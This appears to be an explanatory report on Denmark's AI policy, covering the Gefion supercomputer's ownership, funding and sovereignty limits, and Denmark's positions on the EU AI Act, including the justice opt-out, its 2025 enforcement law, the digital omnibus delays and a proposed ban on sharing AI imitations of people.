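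Computing time on Gefion seems to be getting scarce. Bule said in November 2026 that the supercomputer was close to full capacity, and EIFO's chief executive, Peder Lundquist, expected Danish demand for AI computing to grow at least sixfold within five years (at least 43 per cent a year), EconoTimes reported. Both were explaining why their company needed more capital, so an independent usage figure would be more convincing.

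Public authorities can also use Gefion indirectly. In December 2025, Netcompany moved EASLEY AI, its public-sector AI platform, to Gefion and said its other AI products would follow (Netcompany, 2025). It claimed this removed long-standing barriers for authorities, including uncertainty about regulation and data protection. Hosting data in Denmark settles where it is, but would not have given Køge's health tool the legal basis it lacked.

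In the same statement, Netcompany cited estimates that AI could free about 100,000 full-time positions in the public sector by 2040, more than three times the government's target. Netcompany sells the systems that are supposed to free those positions and is becoming a co-owner of Gefion, the computer that runs them.

### Does Gefion give Denmark digital sovereignty?

Digital sovereignty means that a country can run important digital systems under its own laws and without depending on foreign companies or governments. Gefion comes closest to this in its ownership. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies, even data stored abroad. Such a demand is much harder to enforce on Gefion because its owners and operator are Danish. The data centre belongs to Digital Realty, an American company, but DCAI operates the computer inside it.

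Gefion runs on American technology. Its GPUs, networking and mathematical software come from Nvidia, its processors from Intel and its operating system from Red Hat. Nobody in the United States can easily take back chips that are already in Copenhagen. DCAI is more dependent when it needs spare parts, new software or the next generation of chips, because the American government controls exports of advanced AI chips and could tighten the rules. DCAI chose Nvidia again for the 2026 expansion, which increases its reliance on the company.

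Gefion's owners have always been open about relying on foreign partners. Bache, a scientific director at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, presented Gefion as "a national AI partnership with NVIDIA" (2024). The foundation's chief executive, Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, said at the launch that Denmark would have to cooperate even more with partners around the world. On this view, sovereignty means having enough capacity and expertise at home to be a useful partner, and Denmark could not have made competitive chips itself in any case.

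In November 2026, Lidegaard called Gefion an investment in "Europe's digital sovereignty", according to B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026). Rogaczewski had gone further when EASLEY AI moved to Gefion. He said Europe had been unable to put its ideas into practice because models and infrastructure were mostly outside the continent, and added, "That has now changed," according to GCN's *Denmark deploys Netcompany’s sovereign-AI system across its national supercomputing platform*. Gefion changes where a Danish authority can run a model and who can see its data, but not who makes the chips. An authority that runs a foreign model on Gefion also still depends on the foreign developer for the next version.

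Denmark's reliance on one private foundation is a separate problem, because the foundation can choose its own priorities and voters cannot replace its board. In July 2025 the foundation and EIFO also announced about DKK 600 million for QuNorth, a company that is to buy a quantum computer, according to the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Massive Quantum Investment Secures Denmark the World's Largest and Strongest Quantum Computer*. In the foundation's defence, it paid for something the state had not funded. The November deal reduces its majority, but most of the new money comes from a company that sells to the state.

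### Plans for more computing power

In its June 2026 platform, the government promised to invest with foundations in more supercomputing, which would extend the model behind Gefion. The November investment is the first large step since then, but some parts are more certain than others. Netcompany described its DKK 325 million as an unconditional agreement and expected to complete the purchase the same day. According to the announcement, Denmark intended to provide EIFO's DKK 150 million, and the foundation's contribution was planned.

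The government's other plan is to buy computing power from the EU. The European Commission wants about seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that private consortia will build and operate. On 31 July 2026 Egelund's ministry announced that Denmark was ready to spend up to DKK 750 million over five years on access to one of them, Politiken reported in *Danmark vil købe AI-regnekraft for op til 750 millioner* (2026). Egelund called the situation "untenable" because Denmark depended far too much on countries outside the EU for AI.

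Denmark asked for capacity from a medium-sized gigafactory, which should start with about 14 times Gefion's computing power. Denmark would spend at most DKK 750 million, which is more than the founders first spent on Gefion but would buy only time on a shared machine. The EU has set aside DKK 224 billion for the seven centres, according to Computerworld's *Danmark har gode kort på hånden for at fingre i AI-milliarder* (2026), or an average of DKK 32 billion each. Denmark's maximum is a little over 2 per cent of that average, so it would be a small customer with limited influence over prices and priorities.

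The ministry's announcement set a maximum but did not commit Denmark to a purchase. At the time, the EU had not decided who would build the gigafactories, where they would be, or which countries could buy from them directly. Merima Dzanic, chief operating officer of the trade association Dansk Datacenterindustri, wanted the investment to come to Denmark, and the association called for clear conditions for the industry. A gigafactory would make Denmark less dependent on the Novo Nordisk Foundation and American cloud companies, but its builders would probably have to buy American chips too.

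## What has Denmark wanted from the EU AI Act?

Danish governments have supported common EU rules for AI since 2020, as long as the strict ones cover few systems and do not burden companies more than necessary. Denmark was quick to pass a national law to enforce the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. By 2025, however, it was also asking the European Commission to postpone and simplify parts of the Act. Denmark opened the negotiations on those changes while it held the Council presidency in the second half of that year, and Cyprus concluded them during the next presidency. Over the same period, Danish ministers called for tougher rules for social media and other large platforms.

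### How the Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are allowed if they meet requirements on risk management, documentation, data quality and human oversight. This category includes sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and welfare decisions, and safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Transparency rules for chatbots and programs that generate images, sound or text are meant to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine or its output. Most other systems face few or no specific requirements. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models that many AI services are built on.

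### The 2020 paper

The Commission opened the debate in February 2020 with a white paper on AI. In its reply, the Danish Government accepted new EU rules for serious risks, such as discriminatory decisions and irreversible injuries, where existing law was not the best way to deal with them. In June, the D9+ group of digitally advanced EU countries announced in *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020) that its members would seek a joint position with other states.

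In October, Denmark and 13 other EU member states set out their joint position in *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. Simon Kollerup, minister for industry, business and financial affairs, signed for Denmark. France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands also signed, but Germany and Italy did not. *Politico* (2020) reported that Denmark had initiated the paper.

The Commission had suggested identifying high-risk AI by its sector and intended use. The 14 states thought this would put too many systems in the category and would soon be out of date. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule", identified by an objective method that measured both how serious a possible harm was and how likely it was.

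For other systems, the states preferred self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label, much like the data-ethics label Denmark had planned in its 2019 strategy. They argued that companies would want the label because customers would choose products they trusted. That argument holds when the user is also the buyer, but a person applying for a job or a benefit does not choose the system that assesses the application.

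### The negotiations from 2021 to 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the member states and the European Parliament agreed on it in December 2023. Member states negotiated largely in closed working groups, so it is difficult to identify Denmark's influence on particular clauses. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 countries, including Denmark's, endorsed the agreement.

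The final text included part of what the 14 states had asked for. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, as they had proposed. A provider can also show that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. But the list is still organised by area of use, and the duties for high-risk systems are binding.

The negotiators also narrowed some of the bans. According to a Council document in the Folketing's *Notat af 7/2-24 med orientering om vedtagelsen af AI Act* (2024), the ban on predicting crime would cover only assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police could still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime. The negotiators listed several biometric systems that they had not banned as high-risk.

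### The justice opt-out

Some of the AI Act's police rules do not bind Denmark. The country has had an opt-out from EU justice and home affairs policy since the 1990s, now set out in Protocol No 22 to the EU treaties, and Danish voters chose to keep it in a 2015 referendum. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market, which covers Denmark. However, some of its provisions rest on the EU's power over data protection, and the opt-out applies when these concern police work and criminal justice. Recital 41 of the Act lists the provisions that do not bind Denmark.

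| Provision | Rule in other member states | Exemption for Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Use of such systems in police work and criminal justice |
| Article 5(1)(g) | Bans sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions | Use in police work and criminal justice |
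| Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2)–(6) | Bans police from identifying people live in public places, with exceptions and conditions | The ban and its conditions |
| Article 26(10) | Requires authorisation to search recordings for a suspect by biometric data | The authorisation requirement |

Police in other countries may use live facial recognition only in certain cases, such as searching for people suspected of certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They also need prior approval from a court or independent authority, except in urgent cases. EU law does not impose these limits on the Danish police, so the Folketing has to decide what limits should apply.

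The exemption covers only what the Danish state does in police work and criminal justice, so companies still may not market banned crime-prediction systems in Denmark. The Act's other requirements for high-risk police systems still apply, as do Danish law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Ireland has a similar exemption, according to William Fry's *Ireland's AI Act exemptions*.

### The Danish AI law of 2025

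As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country has to set penalties and appoint authorities to enforce it. Caroline Stage Olsen, the digital minister, introduced a bill for this on 26 February 2025. The Folketing passed it on 8 May, and it took effect on 2 August, the day the Act's penalties began to apply. The Act's bans had applied since February, so for six months nobody could be fined for breaking them.

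The Folketing's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) ("Act on supplementary provisions to the AI regulation") deals almost entirely with the banned practices and divides oversight of them among three authorities.

| Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Agency for Digital Government | Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, collecting facial images in bulk, and emotion recognition at work and in education |
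| Data Protection Agency | Crime prediction and biometric sorting, where the justice opt-out does not apply |
| Danish Court Administration | The courts' administrative use of AI |

When judges use AI in deciding cases, the courts themselves rule on whether the use is lawful. The Agency for Digital Government is Denmark's contact point for the Act and oversees the bodies that will test and certify high-risk systems.

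The authorities can demand information, enter business premises without a court order and examine an AI system on site. They can order a company to comply and temporarily stop it from supplying a system while they investigate. A breach can lead to a fine, and the authorities may publish their decisions. In *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the bill with its explanatory notes, the digital ministry expected the power to inspect without a court order to deter the spread of banned systems. It intended temporary bans only for cases where leaving a system in use during an investigation would be irresponsible.

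The choice of the Agency for Digital Government is open to question because the agency also carries out the government's policy of spreading AI in the public sector. Amnesty had suggested that Udbetaling Danmark's fraud models might amount to social scoring, and the agency would have to decide any such complaint brought under the new law. The ministry answered that the government may not instruct the authorities on individual cases or on their priorities, and that an office with experience of independent supervision would do the work. It also noted that the AI Act has looser requirements than the GDPR for how such authorities are organised. These safeguards protect individual decisions from ministers, but they leave the agency responsible for both promoting and supervising AI.

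Denmark was one of the first member states to pass a national law implementing the AI Act, and may have been the first. PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* (2025) called it the first, while the legal commentary *EU AI Act implementation* called it "one of the first". In September 2025, Cullen International's *Only a few countries have designated AI Act enforcement authorities* (2025) found national AI laws in only two of the 18 EU countries it surveyed, Denmark and Italy. The Italian parliament passed its law that month, four months after the Folketing, so Denmark was first among those 18, but the survey left out nine member states.

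Denmark was early partly because its first law was limited. In September 2025 the Agency for Digital Government sent out a draft of a broader law for consultation (*Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, 2025). It would replace the first law and add supervision of high-risk systems and transparency duties from 2 August 2026. The first law was still in force in mid-July 2026. By then the EU had agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which made the broader law less urgent, although most of the transparency duties were still due to apply from August.

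### How the regulatory sandbox works

In the regulatory sandbox, officials from the Agency for Digital Government and the Data Protection Agency advise companies and public authorities on specific AI projects. The advice covers both the AI Act and the GDPR, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Danish strategies for artificial intelligence*. This is useful because one project often falls under both laws.

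The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause, but authorities may not fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the official guidance in good faith. This makes it less risky to try something new, though the rules still apply. The main limitation is that officials can advise only a few projects in detail.

### Denmark's requests to the Commission

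In 2025 the Commission was preparing its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to increase the use of AI in European companies and public services. The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy* supported the AI Act's risk-based approach but asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on parts of it. The ministry wanted the rules for high-risk AI systems postponed unless the technical standards were ready in time. These standards turn general requirements, such as adequate human oversight, into steps a company can follow and check.

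The ministry also wanted fewer reports of "serious incidents", which under the Act include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Denmark proposed removing these breaches from the definition because other laws already punished them and too many reports could distract authorities from more serious cases. But other laws can punish discrimination only if somebody discovers it, and an unfair algorithm is much harder to notice than an injury. A narrower duty to report such breaches would have addressed the concern about volume without removing the whole category.

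Other requests reflected Danish experience with public-sector AI. The ministry called legal risk a key barrier for public authorities and asked for clearer guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. It suggested a minimum threshold for some of the GDPR's duties to tell people how their data is used and give them access to it. It also wanted municipalities and regions to have the same access to EU-funded computing as companies. It warned that more supercomputers alone would not be enough, because many smaller firms also need good data and practical help to use them.

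On digital sovereignty, the ministry opposed "rigid localisation or exclusion of trusted global providers". In July 2026, Egelund complained that Denmark depended far too much on countries outside the EU. The two positions are compatible, since Denmark can buy European computing power without shutting out American suppliers, but the later government was more worried about dependence.

### The 2025 presidency

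Denmark held the Council presidency from July to December 2025. Stage was responsible for digital policy, while her predecessor Marie Bjerre was minister for European affairs. A presidency chairs the negotiations and sets their agenda and schedule, but is expected to look for compromises rather than push its own national position.

Stage's main digital priority was protecting children online, and she wanted mandatory age checks. She also argued for simpler rules, saying in July that there were "no sacred cows" in EU digital law (Kroet, 2025, *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*). She wanted the Commission's planned simplification package to cover both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. She said "it would be stupid not to do so" if the EU could reduce reporting duties or make the rules easier to interpret.

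The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, had just asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The American government and technology companies were also criticising it. Stage denied that she was responding to American pressure and said Europe needed simpler rules for its own sake. Denmark was one of several parties calling for a delay, so the Commission's later proposal cannot be credited to Danish lobbying alone.

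### What Denmark did with the digital omnibus

The Commission presented the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, with six weeks of the Danish presidency left. One part would amend the AI Act and the other data and privacy laws, including the GDPR. The Commission proposed linking the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the completion of the standards, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

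Denmark only had time to begin the work. After a Council group met on 1 December, 14 member states, not including Denmark, sent written comments, which the Council's secretariat compiled in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025). Denmark then circulated the *Presidency note on the proposal on Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025) for a meeting on 15 December, where the Commission presented the AI proposal.

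The next presidency, held by Cyprus, wrote the first compromise text, as Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* reported. The main steps were:

| Date | Step | Presidency |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the omnibus | Denmark |
| 1–15 December 2025 | Member states hold their first discussions | Denmark |
| 23 January 2026 | First compromise text on the AI Act | Cyprus |
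| 13 May 2026 | Member states' ambassadors confirm a deal with Parliament | Cyprus |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament and Council approve the law | Cyprus |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the law | Ireland |

Once its presidency was over, Denmark could argue for its own position again. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (February 2026), it welcomed Cyprus's decision to replace the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, and said the omnibus's main objective should remain a limited extension of deadlines. It also asked for official guidance at least six months before the high-risk rules applied. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they depart from Denmark's earlier idea of tying any delay to the standards. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to postpone the rules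 a second time.

### The deadlines now in force

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It moved the two main deadlines but left a later deadline for public authorities unchanged.

| High-risk systems | Original deadline | Deadline now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and welfare decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
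| Safety components and products under EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The delay is 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. The law's preamble attributes it to late standards, late preparations in the member states and higher compliance costs than expected.

The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to launch high-risk systems, such as recruitment systems, that may stay outside the high-risk rules for years. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception, and Danish authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older ones into line. These probably include some of the welfare algorithms Amnesty criticised, although the ban on social scoring already applies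 to them.

### Objections to loosening the rules

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, called on the EU to reject the digital omnibus entirely. In *The Digital Omnibus*, it welcomed the member states' removal of several proposed changes to privacy law but warned that others could still weaken people's protection. It argued that simplification "should strengthen rights, not dilute them". In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler implementation of the AI Act but wanted stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, according to a timeline from Mondaq.

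EDRi mainly criticised changes to privacy law that could permanently reduce people's rights. The same criticism could be made of Denmark's wish to limit some GDPR duties. The case for delaying the high-risk rules is stronger, because companies cannot easily prove compliance while the standards are missing. But a delay disadvantages the people these systems assess in the meantime, who have less influence in Brussels than the companies that asked for it.

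The omnibus loosened parts of the Act, but following a Spanish proposal, negotiators also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider can break it without intending such use if the misuse is foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

### Lighter rules for AI, tougher rules for platforms

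Denmark asked for fewer burdens on companies that develop or use AI, but it wanted stricter control of social media. In its June 2026 platform, the new government (Regeringen) promised to lead the EU towards tougher regulation of the technology giants. It wanted a ban on addictive design, a common European age limit for social media and higher taxes on the companies. At home it planned a technology tax to raise DKK 1 billion a year and an age limit of 15, dropping an earlier provision that would have let parents give permission from 13.

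The two policies have different targets and are compatible. Many Danish companies and municipalities use AI systems for ordinary tasks, and extra paperwork can stop a small firm from trying one. Large platforms earn money by keeping users online, while children and their parents bear much of the harm. Stage argued for simplification on the grounds that Europe had to "stand on our own feet" in technology, but she also insisted that every company operating in Europe follow European rules.

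The tension is greatest where the same law covers both American technology giants and Danish start-ups. The AI Act does, so a general delay helps both. Stage also wanted to simplify the DSA, although it is the EU's main law for making large platforms protect children. Cutting duplicate reports need not weaken that protection, but the platforms could use the revision to ask for further cuts.

### The bill on AI imitations

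Denmark's best-known proposal on AI and individual rights would make it illegal to share digital imitations of people's personal characteristics, such as their face or voice. Jakob Engel-Schmidt, then minister of culture, promoted it during the presidency and wanted other EU countries to introduce similar protection against deepfakes (realistic but false images, video or sound). The EU's new ban covers AI systems that produce sexual material, while the Danish bill would also cover a fake political speech or advertisement and would apply to the person who shares it.

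Kroet wrote in July 2025 that Denmark had already adopted the imitation bill, but eleven months later the new government still listed it among the bills it intended to introduce. The Folketing took ten weeks to pass the short law on AI supervision in 2025. At that pace, an imitation bill introduced at the opening of parliament in October 2026 would reach its final vote in mid-December, so it was probably not yet law at the start of that month.
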